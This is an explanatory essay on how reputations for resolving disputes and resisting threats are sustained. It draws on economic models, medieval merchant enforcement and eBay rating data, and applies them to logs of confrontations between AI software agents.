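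### What keeps a reputation alive

Cripps and colleagues think a model of lasting reputation needs some way to renew doubt about a player's type. They mention several, including a 2001 model by Mailath and Samuelson in which the type can change over time. A software agent's type could change if its operator retrains the model or a new owner takes it over. Readers then can't be sure that old concessions came from the agent's current policy, and an agent with a bad record gets another chance to prove itself.

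Even rare changes of type are enough, according to a 2012 result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson that Wolitzky reports. Suppose the player's type is redrawn each period with a small probability $\rho$, and each redraw gives the committed type with probability $\mu$. At any point in its history, the player can then expect at least as much as a newcomer with an initial reputation of $\rho\mu$. The possible shortfall from the ideal payoff grows only with $\ln(1/\rho\mu)$. If $\mu$ is 10%, making redraws a hundred times rarer, from 1% to 0.01% per period, increases this shortfall by only about two thirds.

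Withholding part of the log can also help. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) describes a rating system, designed by Ekmekci (2011), under which a patient seller works hard in almost every period in at least one equilibrium. A coarse rating keeps buyers from becoming nearly certain about the seller based on thousands of old sales, so a lapse can still lower the seller's rating.

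In a 2011 model by Liu, buyers must pay to see more of a seller's record. In a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz, they see only a fixed number of recent periods. Wolitzky explains that the second model produces endless cycles in which trust rises gradually after each betrayal, and the seller betrays a buyer again once the last betrayal has dropped out of view. The seller keeps rebuilding its reputation, but a clean recent record becomes a sign that another betrayal is coming. The cycles depend on the seller gaining more from betrayal when buyers trust it more.

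Pei finds a more encouraging result under the opposite assumption, that the player gives up less by behaving well when its partner trusts it. In his model, buyers see only how often a seller took each action in its last $K$ sales, not the order. A patient seller can secure roughly its commitment payoff even if $K$ is 1, but buyers are sure to do about as well as possible only if $K$ is small enough.

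According to Pei, buyers can be worse off with more information because a longer record lets more of them see a lapse but gives each of them less reason to react to it. Suppose a seller cheats in one sale out of every $K$. A buyer who sees one lapse among 50 sales knows that the seller isn't committed to honesty, but puts the chance of being cheated this time at only about 2%. The buyer keeps trusting the seller, so the seller can keep cheating at that rate.

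The running example has nearly the payoffs that Pei assumes, since refusing lowers the target's payoff by 3 when someone challenges it and by nothing when nobody does. The same reasoning would make an occasional concession much less damaging than it is in Kreps and Wilson's model. A challenger that sees one concession among ten answers, and concludes that the target concedes one time in ten, expects to earn $4 \times 0.1 - 4 \times 0.9 = -3.2$ from a demand, so it stays away. But Pei's sellers act in every period and buyers can later count those actions, whereas a target adds to its log only when someone challenges it.

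### When concern for the record does harm

In all these models, a good reputation leads to better behaviour. Ely and Välimäki showed in 2003 that it can also make behaviour worse. Their example is a car mechanic whose customers can't tell whether a car needs a new engine or just a tune-up. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic did, but not which the cars needed.

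An honest mechanic who replaces an engine now looks a little more like a bad one. The mechanic may then do a tune-up on a car that needs a new engine, to protect their record. Customers who foresee this have no reason to come. *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) summarises the result as a loss of everything the two sides could have gained from dealing with each other.

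Deb and colleagues find a similar breakdown between two long-lived parties. In their model, an employer doesn't know whether an expert is good, and a success would prove that it is. A good expert therefore takes on risky projects as well as sound ones, and the failures hurt the employer. If the employer would lose overall by letting the expert run every risky project, it never employs the expert, even if it is almost certain that the expert is good. This holds as long as the relationship continues in some form after the expert has proved itself. They show that agreeing to part ways at that point can make the relationship work, because the expert no longer gains by forcing a success. They use this to argue for term limits for politicians.

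An agent with a reputation for resolve could run into the same problem as the mechanic. Suppose an online shop's agent receives both justified refund claims and attempts at extortion, and its log records only whether it paid. Paying a justified claim makes the agent look like an easy target, so it may refuse. Refusing protects its reputation for resolve but damages its reputation for honesty, and customers with good claims stop dealing with the shop.

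### What an exact machine log leaves out

Software can record every message and payment without error. Any remaining uncertainty is about the circumstances of an action, and sometimes about whether the log is complete.

A log may show that an agent fought back but not whether anyone had really threatened it. In an example from *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025), a defender receives a private and slightly unreliable signal of whether an opponent has attacked, then decides whether to fight. Later opponents see only how often it fought. A defender that fought half the time may have been answering attacks or fighting at random. An opponent that suspects the fighting was random has no reason to refrain from attacking.

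The defender's payoffs determine which explanation opponents should believe. If fighting lowers its payoff less after a real attack than without one, a rational defender that fights half the time will fight when it detects attacks. A patient defender can then secure its full deterrence payoff. If fighting lowers its payoff more after a real attack, observers should expect the defender to fight mainly when nobody has attacked. If committed defenders are rare and the signal is right 95% of the time, then with one choice of payoffs the defender gets at least about 0.95 in the favourable case and only about 0.62 in the unfavourable one.

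The favourable result also requires that opponents don't seriously suspect the defender of being a type that fights at random. That suspicion may be harder to rule out for an AI agent than for a government, because software can malfunction. An agent that wants to deter threats would benefit from a log that includes the threats, so that readers can see what it was reacting to.

The log may also omit the stakes. Suppose a threat, if carried out, would reduce the target's payoff by 2, while meeting the demand would reduce it by 4. Even an ordinary target would refuse, so a reader can't infer the target's type from the refusal. If 45 of 50 recorded refusals were like this, the log would look impressive but only five entries would be useful. The size of the demand is usually easy to record, but the target may be the only one who knows how much the threat would harm it.

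Errors caused by private settlements always make the target look tougher than it is. An agent might refuse a demand in the log while its owner pays through another channel. If an ordinary target concedes to 20% of demands and its owner hides nine out of ten concessions, a concession appears in the log in only 2% of encounters. After 50 encounters, there is a 36% chance that the log contains no concessions. A reader who initially thought the target was equally likely to be tough or ordinary would then put the chance that it is tough at 73%.

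But a single recorded concession would still prove that this target was ordinary, because a tough target's log never contains one. The first of Cripps and colleagues' conditions therefore fails, and the ordinary target can't expect readers to treat a recorded concession as an error. It has less incentive to refuse than under a perfect log, because most concessions stay hidden, but that incentive doesn't disappear as its reputation grows.

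Leaving encounters out of the log can do more damage. In Pei (2025), *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each can delete entries from its own record before the next meeting. Members that expect to live long enough almost never cooperate. A member can always keep its existing record by deleting the latest entry, so misbehaviour never makes its prospects worse. It cooperates only when a new good entry would improve its prospects by a worthwhile amount, which can happen in only a negligible share of the periods in a long life.

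The same thing happens if members can add invented entries and the genuine ones are noisy. Members with lives of intermediate length can sometimes sustain some cooperation, depending on whether they can add or delete entries and on how their payoffs interact. Pei's earlier *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) also lets a player erase past actions, but in that model opponents think the player might be an honest type. As the player's expected life grows, opponents learn about its type more and more slowly, so its reputation stops being useful.

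These results concern cooperation and honesty, but a target faces much the same choice, because once challenged, it does better in that encounter by conceding than by refusing. If its operator can delete concessions unnoticed, the target loses its main reason to refuse. Pei assumes that readers can't see how many entries are missing or how long a member has been active. An operator could remove that doubt by numbering encounters in sequence and having someone else keep the count, so that a deleted concession would at least leave a visible gap.

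## Medieval merchants and their shared records of misconduct

A complete log achieves little unless somebody reads it and acts on it. In *community enforcement*, third parties punish misconduct they learn about, so someone who cheats one partner also loses business with others. The best-known cases come from medieval trade, where merchants dealt over long distances and a cheat could leave town before any court heard the complaint. Most of these cases concern honesty, but some merchants also faced rulers who could take their goods, a situation much closer to a confrontation.

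### Letters about dishonest agents

In the eleventh century the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa, shipped goods around the Muslim Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports to sell them and send back the money. An agent could keep the goods or report a lower price than he had received, and the merchant would struggle to prove it. Hundreds of the traders' letters survive because a synagogue in old Cairo stored papers that might mention God.

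In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) used these documents to argue that the traders kept their agents honest through a coalition. Merchants passed on news of misconduct, and an agent who cheated one of them could expect the others not to hire him. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, Greif (1993) supported the argument with a simple game-theoretic model.

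Greif argues that even merchants who have lost nothing to a known cheat have reason not to hire him, however capable he is. He costs more to employ, even if he is no more dishonest by nature than anyone else, because he has less to lose by cheating. Nobody else will hire him, so he could lose only his present job, whereas an agent with a good name could lose a whole career.

Suppose an agent could steal 30 and values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. Each year there is also a one-in-five chance that his job ends for reasons unrelated to his conduct. An agent with a good reputation would immediately find another merchant to hire him, so a wage of 3 a year is worth 30 to him in total, just enough to keep him honest. No other merchant would hire a known cheat after his job ended, so a merchant would have to pay him about 8.4 a year to keep him honest. Merchants therefore avoid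 him to save money, not to protect each other.

Avoiding a cheat works only if merchants expect each other to do it. If they expected others to overlook the offence, he would have as much to lose by cheating as anyone else, and nobody would gain by avoiding him. A cheat whom merchants expect others to avoid is in much the same position as a target that has conceded in Kreps and Wilson's model, with no reputation left to protect.

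### Did reputation or the courts keep agents honest?

According to *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012), about 15% of the content of the traders' surviving letters discusses other traders' behaviour. By contrast, a study it cites of thousands of letters in a sixteenth-century Genoese archive found none that shared the details of a deal with anyone outside that deal.

Some of the letters show how reports of misconduct could hurt a trader. When other traders accused Abūn ben Sadaqa of embezzling a Maghribi's money, he complained that people were ashamed to receive his letters. He later cleared his name but still struggled to find partners. Another trader, Samhūn ben Da'ud, wrote that letters condemning him had reached everyone. Faille, reviewing a book by Greif, explains that Samhūn had asked an associate in Egypt to pay two of his creditors, and the associate had not done so. News of the default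 crossed the Mediterranean and damaged Samhūn's reputation, though he may have meant to pay.

In *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) read the same documents and call Greif's account untenable. They argue that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents, much as European merchants did, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts informally. But this network had no clear membership, and its members also did business with outsiders.

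Greif replied by rereading the disputed letters. In Abūn's case, he says, his critics relied on a translation that mentions a "court", but the original word, *majlis*, could mean any gathering place. He finds at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents in all the legal cases his critics cite. In one collection of 745 documents, he counts at most six court papers that might come from such disputes.

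Edwards and Ogilvie warned that such counts could mislead, because Muslim courts would have recorded their cases in Arabic script, and those records might never have reached the synagogue's store. Greif answers that Jewish courts still heard most civil cases at the time, and that the store contains many Arabic documents.

Greif acknowledges that a court which deterred cheating would also hear few cases, so the counts can't settle the argument. His better evidence is of people who had no part in a dispute but changed how they dealt with the accused. Around 1040, a merchant named Ya'qūb accused his agent Yahyā of keeping money from a sale. Yahyā complained that people who owed him money were now holding it back. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute this to a separate debt, but Greif and the historians he cites connect it with the dispute over the sale.

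The same case also shows traders using reputation alongside the courts. Ya'qūb had already gone to court several times and now threatened to denounce Yahyā to Jewish communities "in east and west" unless the court settled the matter. But the traders kept track of accusers as well as the accused, and the head of the Jewish community in North Africa reassured Yahyā that people remembered Ya'qūb's earlier false claims.

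Greif thinks that courts helped to define and publicise misconduct, and he never claimed that the traders did without them. The two sides disagree mainly about how much the courts contributed and how closed the group was. On either reading, traders shared news about each other and sometimes lost business because of it.

### A judge who keeps the record

Letters work less well as a community grows, because nobody can follow every deal. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled a solution based on the private judges who applied merchants' own commercial law, known as the *law merchant*. They had in mind the Champagne fairs in France, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. The judges in their model can't seize anyone's property, so they rely on merchants' concern for future business.

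In the model, no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody can see how a partner has treated others. Two honest traders each earn 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1 while the partner makes a loss, and if both cheat, both earn nothing. Without any further institution, everyone cheats. Each encounter with the judge in place has six steps:

1. Before trading, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
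2. The two trade, each either honestly or by cheating.
3. A trader who consulted the judge beforehand can pay to bring a complaint.
4. The judge investigates and awards damages if an honest trader was cheated.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
6. The judge adds any unpaid judgment to the cheat's permanent record.

Traders deal honestly only if both have consulted the judge and neither has an unpaid judgment against them. A trader with an unpaid judgment can therefore expect no further profitable trade.

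Let $Q$ be the price of consulting the judge, $G$ the extra gain from cheating and $F$ what it costs a cheat to pay the judgment. If traders value each trade at a fraction $d$ of the one before, the system needs

$$\frac{d}{1-d}(1-Q) \ge F \ge G.$$

The left side is the value of all future honest trade, after paying the judge each time. This value must be at least $F$, or a cheat would rather leave the market than pay. $F$ must be at least $G$, or it would be worth cheating and then paying. The victim must also receive enough to cover the cost of complaining, or nobody would report cheating.

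Milgrom and colleagues give an extreme example in which the system still works. An honest trade earns each trader 1, cheating earns 7, consulting the judge costs 1/3, and a complaint costs 3. Half of any damages is lost in the transfer. If traders value each trade at 90% of the one before, their future trade is worth $9 \times 2/3 = 6$. A judgment of 6 cancels the extra gain from cheating and leaves the victim with 3, which just covers the cost of the complaint. Nobody actually cheats, so traders pay only the 1/3 to consult the judge.

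### Why traders pay to consult the judge

If everyone else checks their partners' records, cheating is rare, and a single trader could save money by not checking. But if no one checked, cheats would have nothing to fear. Milgrom and colleagues solve this problem by allowing complaints only from traders who consulted the judge beforehand. A trader who skips the check can't complain, so their partner will cheat them. Paying a third for the check and earning 1 from the trade is better than earning nothing, so traders check records for their own benefit, which also keeps everyone else honest.

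Records of threats raise this problem on only one side. A challenger gains directly from reading a target's log, because it wants to find someone who will concede. Other agents may have little reason to check a challenger's log and refuse to deal with that challenger for the sake of its past targets. Without something like the judge's rule about complaints, many agents could use a shared log to find weak targets while few use it to identify aggressive challengers.

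### Why a summary can be enough

The judge tells traders only whether their partner has an unpaid judgment, rather than showing them a full log. This is all they need to decide whether to trade. Because the judge has already investigated the dispute, traders don't have to track down the partner's previous partners and ask what happened.

The summary also lets cheats clear their records by paying the judgment. A similar one-line summary for resolve might show whether a target had ever conceded. But no later payment can undo a concession the way damages undo the harm of cheating. If the summary never expired, an agent would carry a permanent mark for one small payment, even if its operator had since replaced its policy.

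### A judge who demands bribes

Anyone who keeps a record can threaten to falsify it. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who tells an honest trader to pay a bribe or face a false report of an unpaid judgment. They assume the judge is already committed to carrying out the threat, because otherwise the trader could treat it as a bluff and refuse to pay. This part of the model concerns resolve, with the judge as challenger and the trader as target.

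In this equilibrium, a trader who has never paid a bribe refuses the judge's demand for one and misses one trade. The judge loses the fee for that trade and gains nothing. But once a trader has paid, the judge will demand as much as possible before every later trade, leaving the trader with no future profit. The judge meets the same trader repeatedly and remembers who has paid, so a log shared with nobody is enough to deter a trader from paying the first bribe.

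Refusing to pay a bribe isn't always better, though. In the extreme example above, a trader who refuses keeps future trade worth 6. A trader who pays a very small bribe will lose that future trade anyway, so may as well cheat once, which brings in $7 - 1/3 \approx 6.7$. The trader would pay, and the equilibrium would break down. If cheating earned 6 instead of 7, paying and then cheating would bring in only about 5.7, so the trader would refuse. Protecting traders against a corrupt judge can therefore require the gain from cheating to be smaller than the basic system needs it to be.

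Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a real unpaid judgment. The judge and the trader both gain from the bribe, and the people they harm don't find out until later. An operator that ran a shared log for AI agents could make a similar deal with an agent that wanted to hide its concessions or threats.

Historians have challenged the account of the fairs behind this model. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public authorities enforced contracts there, rather than private judges or merchant associations. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, rejects the popular story of a special medieval merchant law and argues that merchants had little need for one. Milgrom and colleagues call their model a stylisation, and say that merchants at the fairs did not have to ask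 about each partner because officials controlled who could enter. The model shows that a simple record could keep traders honest without force, but it is weak evidence that this happened in Champagne.

### Communities without a record

Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that strangers with no shared record can sometimes keep each other honest, even if each knows only what happened in their own encounters. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe the mechanism, which economists call *contagion*. People stay honest because they fear setting off a chain in which anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating every later partner, those partners do the same, and honest trade eventually collapses.

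How well this deters cheating depends on the number of traders and how patient they are. Suppose 1,000 traders meet in random pairs, and anyone who is cheated cheats from then on. Two honest traders earn 1 each, and cheating an honest partner earns 2. After one trader cheats, the number of cheaters roughly doubles each round at first, reaching about 400 after nine rounds and more than 980 after twelve. For most of that time, the first cheater still meets mainly honest partners and earns 2 from each.

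A rough calculation from these average rates gives the patience that traders need:

| How news of cheating spreads | Lowest value of the next round, relative to this one, that keeps traders honest |
|---|---|
| Everyone reads a shared record and avoids the cheat | 50% |
| Contagion among 1,000 traders | about 93% |
| Contagion among 1,000,000 traders | about 96.5% |

News needs only about ten more rounds to spread through a community a thousand times larger, so size alone doesn't rule out contagion. But victims must also be willing to cheat others in turn. A patient victim might prefer to accept the loss and stay honest, because cheating others would hasten a collapse that also hurts them. Ellison showed in 1994 that a milder punishment, which lets the community return to honest trade, can solve this problem if people are patient enough.

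Mistakes are a more serious threat. If each of the 1,000 traders accidentally cheated once in 10,000 trades, there would be about a 10% chance each round that one of them would set off a collapse. Milgrom and colleagues note that Kandori called the arrangement "brittle" for this reason. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* notes that Kandori's model and many later ones leave out such errors.

Contagion also punishes people who did nothing wrong, because without a record nobody knows who started it. Kandori's second result is that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if it keeps a record in the form of a label for each member, such as a reputation or a licence, and updates the labels systematically.

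Contagion is even less useful against concessions. A victim of cheating knows about it and has a reason to react, but when a target concedes in private, the only other party that knows is the challenger, which has no reason to react because it got what it wanted. Without a shared record, later challengers may never learn that the target gave in, and the challenger's future partners may never learn that it made a threat.

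### Merchants against rulers

A medieval ruler could seize a foreign merchant's goods, raise taxes above the agreed rate or fail to stop a mob from robbing the merchant's lodgings. Merchants could rarely fight back. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds allowed rulers to commit to protecting foreign merchants. If every merchant would stay away after any one of them was abused, a ruler who wanted trade had good reason to protect them all.

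A later book chapter by Greif, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, explains why one merchant's anger isn't enough to restrain a ruler. At the most profitable level of trade, an extra merchant adds almost nothing to the total profit, so the ruler loses little when one leaves.

Suppose a city has 1,000 merchants, each trading goods worth 100 per season. The city charges a 10% tax and spends half of it on protection, so it can save 5 by leaving one merchant unprotected. If $x$ merchants come, total trade is worth $x(2{,}000 - x)/10$, which is highest when $x$ is 1,000. The city values each season at 90% of the one before. Its loss then depends on who stays away afterwards:

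| Who stays away for good | What the city loses in later seasons |
|---|---|
| Only the victim | less than 0.1 |
| The victim and four others who heard about it | about 1.1 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 45,000 |

In the model, news that reaches only a few friends isn't enough to deter the city, and this holds for any circle of friends that doesn't grow with the market. A guild deters the city by telling everyone and calling for an *embargo*, in which all its members stop trading with the city. Even if the guild noticed the abuse of a single merchant only once in a thousand times, the city would lose 45 on average, nine times what it saved.

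Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders a 10% tariff instead of the usual 5%. The traders could have paid it, but they refused together and sent their goods to Tunisia, and he withdrew the increase after a year. They had no formal guild, but they didn't need one to find out about the tariff because it affected all of them.

### When some merchants give in

An embargo tempts merchants to break it, because when few merchants come, each is worth more to the city, and the city has an interest in treating them well. The chapter describes how Bruges tried to use this against the Hansa, a league of German trading towns. During an embargo in 1358, the city offered Cologne special trading privileges. Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms two years later.

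In 1280, German merchants joined other foreign merchants in moving their trade away from Bruges, and returned after the city promised better treatment. Bruges then kept its promises to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans, whose local association couldn't control merchants elsewhere. The Germans learned from this failure, and after their towns imposed an embargo on Norway in 1284, they excluded merchants from Bremen who refused to take part. By 1307 they were organised well enough to make Bruges respect their rights by imposing their own embargo.

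A guild needed to know which rulers mistreated merchants and which of its own members kept trading with them. In 1343, during an embargo on the Persian city of Tabriz, a sick Genoese merchant travelled home through the city. His father had to explain this to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which accepted the excuse partly because the merchant had carried no goods. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute that guilds needed such discipline to maintain an embargo. In their version of the model, a guild only needs to be able to restrict its membership.

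If AI agents formed a similar alliance, a shared log would make concessions more harmful to the agent that makes them, in a way that the chain-store models leave out. A target that gave in would attract more challengers and might also lose the support of its allies, who could see that it had abandoned their shared position.

The guild cases are the closest in this history to a reputation for resolve, but they differ from an ordinary confrontation because the rulers wanted the merchants to come back. Greif's chapter argues that this is why powerful rulers often helped foreign merchants to organise. A ruler could make believable promises, and so attract more trade, if everyone would hear about any abuses.

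### A shared log also exposes the challenger

A log entry that shows a target conceding normally also shows who threatened it. Later challengers can use the entry to find an easy target, but the first challenger's future partners can use it to avoid that challenger. A shared log therefore gives agents more reason to avoid making threats, as well as more reason to avoid conceding to them.

In the running example, a challenger gains 4 when the target concedes. Suppose it also expects to do ordinary business with $m$ other agents, each deal being worth 1 to it, and that a share $r$ of them will refuse to deal with a known challenger. Even if the target is certain to concede, the demand earns only

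$$4 - rm.$$

A challenger with 100 future partners loses by making the demand if more than 4% of them would then refuse to deal with it. The prospect of these refusals can deter the challenger even when the target has no reputation for resolve.

The deterrent depends on the challenger having honest business to lose. An agent built only to extort money has none, and one that can return under a new name would lose little. Sicily's ruler backed down because he wanted the traders' goods, and the Norwegians made amends in 1284 because the embargo had cut off their grain and caused a famine.

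It also depends on somebody recording the threat. A cheated merchant could gain by complaining, because the judge might award damages. A target that has conceded may want to keep quiet, since future challengers would also learn from its report that it gives in to threats. The challenger wants to avoid a boycott, so both sides may prefer to leave the encounter out of the log. The log could therefore be least likely to include the concessions that would most clearly expose a challenger.

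One solution would be to publish the demand but not the target's answer. The challenger's future partners would still learn about the threat, and the target could report it without revealing that it had conceded. But a target that refused would get no credit for refusing, and would have to rely on other agents to punish the challenger. Those agents would also need some way to check the report, because an agent could invent a threat to damage a rival, much as Ya'qūb was known for making false claims.

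## Ratings on online marketplaces

Medieval merchants waited for letters, or paid a judge, to learn how a stranger had behaved. On the auction site eBay, a buyer can look up a seller's record for free in seconds. Until 2008, eBay let the buyer and the seller rate each other after each sale as positive, neutral or negative and add a short comment. It published the ratings, and for years it gave each member a net score, which was the number of people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones.

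Buyers usually pay before they see the goods, so most ratings concern the seller's honesty and the quality of the goods. But members also threaten each other with bad ratings, and some of those threatened give in. These cases show how people respond to threats when a permanent public record is at stake.

### What strangers learned from the record

*Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) studied eBay's data from early 1999. Few buyers could rely on their own experience of a seller, because in a sample of 1,000 sellers, 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once in five months.

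Buyers rated the seller after 52% of 36,233 sales, even though they had little to gain by rating someone they would probably never meet again. Of those ratings, 99.1% were positive. Resnick and Zeckhauser attributed both facts to courtesy. People thanked each other after a good sale and often kept quiet after a bad one.

The few complaints still carried information. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated how likely a buyer was to report a problem, given the seller's earlier ratings:

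| Seller's earlier ratings | Estimated chance of a reported problem |
|---|---|
| None | 1.91% |
| 100 positive | 0.18% |
| 100 positive, 3 neutral or negative | 0.53% |

A buyer who used these estimates to skip the riskier half of the listings would have avoided more than four fifths of the reported problems. eBay's net score obscured much of this difference in risk. Three negative ratings lowered a score of 100 only to 97, although they were associated with almost three times the risk.

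Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, tested whether buyers would pay more to a seller with a good record. They ran an experiment with John Swanson, an established dealer in vintage postcards who had a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He created seven new seller names and prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. He sold one lot from each pair under his own name and the other under a new name, with the assignment made at random. Packaging, shipping and answers to questions were the same for both lots.

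Swanson sold 63% of the lots he listed under his own name and 56% of those he listed under new names. After allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more when he used his established name, with an uncertainty range from just below zero to nearly 19%. Some of the premium may also reflect bidders' own experience with Swanson, because people who had rated him before made up 17% of the bidders on lots under his name and 11% on the others.

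In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new names one or two negative ratings each. These ratings had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay, though the test covered only 35 pairs of lots. The researchers suspect that most buyers looked at the net score and never opened the detailed record.

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found that their sales grew by 5% a week before their first negative rating and fell by 8% a week after it. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have about 163 a week after ten weeks of growth, or about 43 after ten weeks of decline. Later negative ratings hurt sales much less, but they arrived 25% faster than the first.

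The faster complaints have at least two possible explanations. Resnick and Zeckhauser had suggested that buyers might complain more readily about a seller whom others had already criticised, which they called "stoning". A seller whose record is no longer clean may also take less care, because there is less reputation left to protect. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received unusually many negative ratings just before leaving.

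### Sellers who hit back

Until 2008, an eBay seller could respond to a buyer's bad rating by giving the buyer one too. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found that this could hurt many buyers when they sold, because eBay's score combined the ratings members received as buyers and as sellers, and about 65% of the members in one of the paper's datasets were both.

In about 700,000 sales in seven countries from 2006 and 2007, around 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left ratings. Both sides left one in 64% of sales, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently. The two ratings also matched more closely when the seller rated second (0.88, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement) than when the buyer did (0.35).

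The timing of bad ratings suggests that some sellers were retaliating against buyers who complained, although some matching bad ratings are innocent, since a lost parcel can leave both sides unhappy. When both ratings were bad, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a bad rating typically did so within a day if the buyer had complained, but took about three days if the buyer had been positive. Buyers seem to have understood the risk of retaliation. In more than 70% of the sales where only the buyer complained, the buyer had waited until the seller had left a positive rating.

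In these disputes the seller acts as challenger, threatening the buyer with a bad rating unless the buyer keeps quiet. Unlike most threats, this one takes only a moment to carry out. Anger probably explains some of the retaliation, but Bolton and colleagues point out that future buyers can also see the retaliation in the seller's record, which may discourage them from complaining. The shared log therefore helped sellers build a reputation for carrying out threats.

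It did nothing comparable for buyers who gave in. A buyer who dropped a justified complaint left either no rating or a positive one, so nobody reading the record could tell that buyer from a satisfied customer. A log can therefore contain every rating and still show none of these concessions.

### Two ways to protect honest complaints

Bolton and colleagues compared two ways to keep sellers from retaliating against buyers who complain. Under a *blind* system, neither side sees the other's rating until both have had their chance to leave one. The other remedy lets buyers add extra ratings that sellers can't answer. Either could weaken members' habit of repaying good ratings with good ratings, and fewer people might then report sales that went well.

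The 2013 version of *Engineering Trust* describes tests of both designs in laboratory markets, run before eBay made its choice. It reports that changing how ratings flow through the system can lead to more accurate records, more trust and more efficient trade.

eBay chose the extra ratings and introduced them in 2007. It published them only as averages, so a seller couldn't work out which buyer had left a low one. In 2008 it went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings for buyers at all. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) used that change to study what happens when a market becomes more transparent. Sellers with poor ratings beforehand tended to receive better ones afterwards, though still worse than other sellers'.

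### Trading one bad rating for another

From 2004, eBay also let two members withdraw their ratings of each other if both agreed. eBay meant this to reward sellers who fixed problems, but dishonest members could use it to pressure the other party. A seller who had sent nothing could leave a negative rating for a buyer who had paid in full. The buyer could then have that rating withdrawn only by agreeing to withdraw their own rating of the seller.

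*Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) found that the option to withdraw ratings made conflict worse in laboratory markets. Some buyers limited the damage and helped protect the accuracy of the record by refusing to bargain with their ratings, even when this left them worse off.

*Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets* (Bolton, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) then tested a small change to the feedback revision rule. Students traded in pairs for 60 rounds. If both agreed to trade, the buyer decided whether to pay 100 units while the seller chose a quality between 0 and 100%. Each percentage point of quality reduced the seller's earnings by 1 unit and was worth 3 units to the buyer. The two then rated each other and had a chance to make up for a missed payment or low quality.

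Some groups couldn't withdraw ratings. In others, an agreement between the two sides turned every negative rating into a positive one. In a third set, the two sides could agree to reopen the ratings, but each then decided alone whether to change the one they had given.

| Result in rounds where the pair traded | No withdrawal | Joint withdrawal | Each side decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who delivered nothing but ended up with a positive rating | 8% | 49% | 5% |
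| Buyers who never paid but ended up with a positive rating | 11% | 50% | 7% |
| Buyers who paid at the first opportunity | 77% | 57% | 88% |

Under joint withdrawal, about half of the worst cheats ended up with a clean result. Letting each side decide alone stopped people from using withdrawal to bargain, because forgiving the other person no longer improved their own record. Buyers also paid more often than when nobody could withdraw a rating. Bolton and colleagues suggest that being able to revise ratings may help the two sides agree on what counts as a satisfactory deal.

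The same danger exists for a log of confrontations. If the two parties can delete an entry by agreement, a challenger can demand its deletion along with the payment.

### Buyers who threaten sellers

Buyers can also threaten sellers with bad ratings. Sellers told Bolton and colleagues about this kind of blackmail. The evidence was anecdotal, though, and dishonest sellers appeared to be the bigger problem. Zeckhauser once made such a threat over a counterfeit watch. He and Resnick report in a note that these threats don't always work, and that he doesn't always carry them out.

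The 2008 change made sellers more vulnerable to threats of a bad review, since they could no longer give the buyer a bad rating in return. eBay's rules forbid members to use such threats to get concessions. A ban is needed partly because the rating system rewards sellers for giving in.

Suppose a buyer threatens a negative rating unless the seller grants an undeserved refund that would cost the seller 4. The rating would put off a share $r$ of the $m$ later buyers, each of whom would bring a profit of 1. Refusing therefore costs the seller $rm$, and paying costs 4. With 100 later buyers, the seller does better by paying if the rating would put off more than 4% of them. The case for paying gets stronger as more people read the record.

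The opposite happens in the chain-store models, where a larger audience makes conceding worse. Those models assume that the log records the concession. On eBay, a refund made under threat stays private and the seller keeps a clean record, while a seller who refuses may get lasting negative feedback.

Publishing the refund could lead the seller to refuse it. If a bad rating would put off ten of the 100 later buyers, refusing costs the seller 10 and a secret refund costs 4. But if the refund appeared in the log and two later buyers copied the demand, refunding all three would cost 12, so the seller would do better to refuse the first. Whether a shared log discourages concessions therefore depends on both what it records and how many people read it.

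### Silent buyers and inflated scores

Some buyers withhold negative ratings for reasons other than fear of retaliation. Nosko and Tadelis found in 2015 that eBay buyers complained much more often than they left negative ratings, even though sellers could no longer retaliate directly.

A dishonest seller can go unnoticed for some time because buyers often leave no rating after a bad sale. Resnick and Zeckhauser assumed that one sale in ten goes wrong even with an honest seller. From the ratings, they then calculated that a dissatisfied buyer was only about 3% as likely to complain as a satisfied buyer was to leave praise. A seller who cheated in half of all sales could therefore collect about 30 positive ratings before the first negative one. A record would be more useful if it also showed how many sales had ended without a rating.

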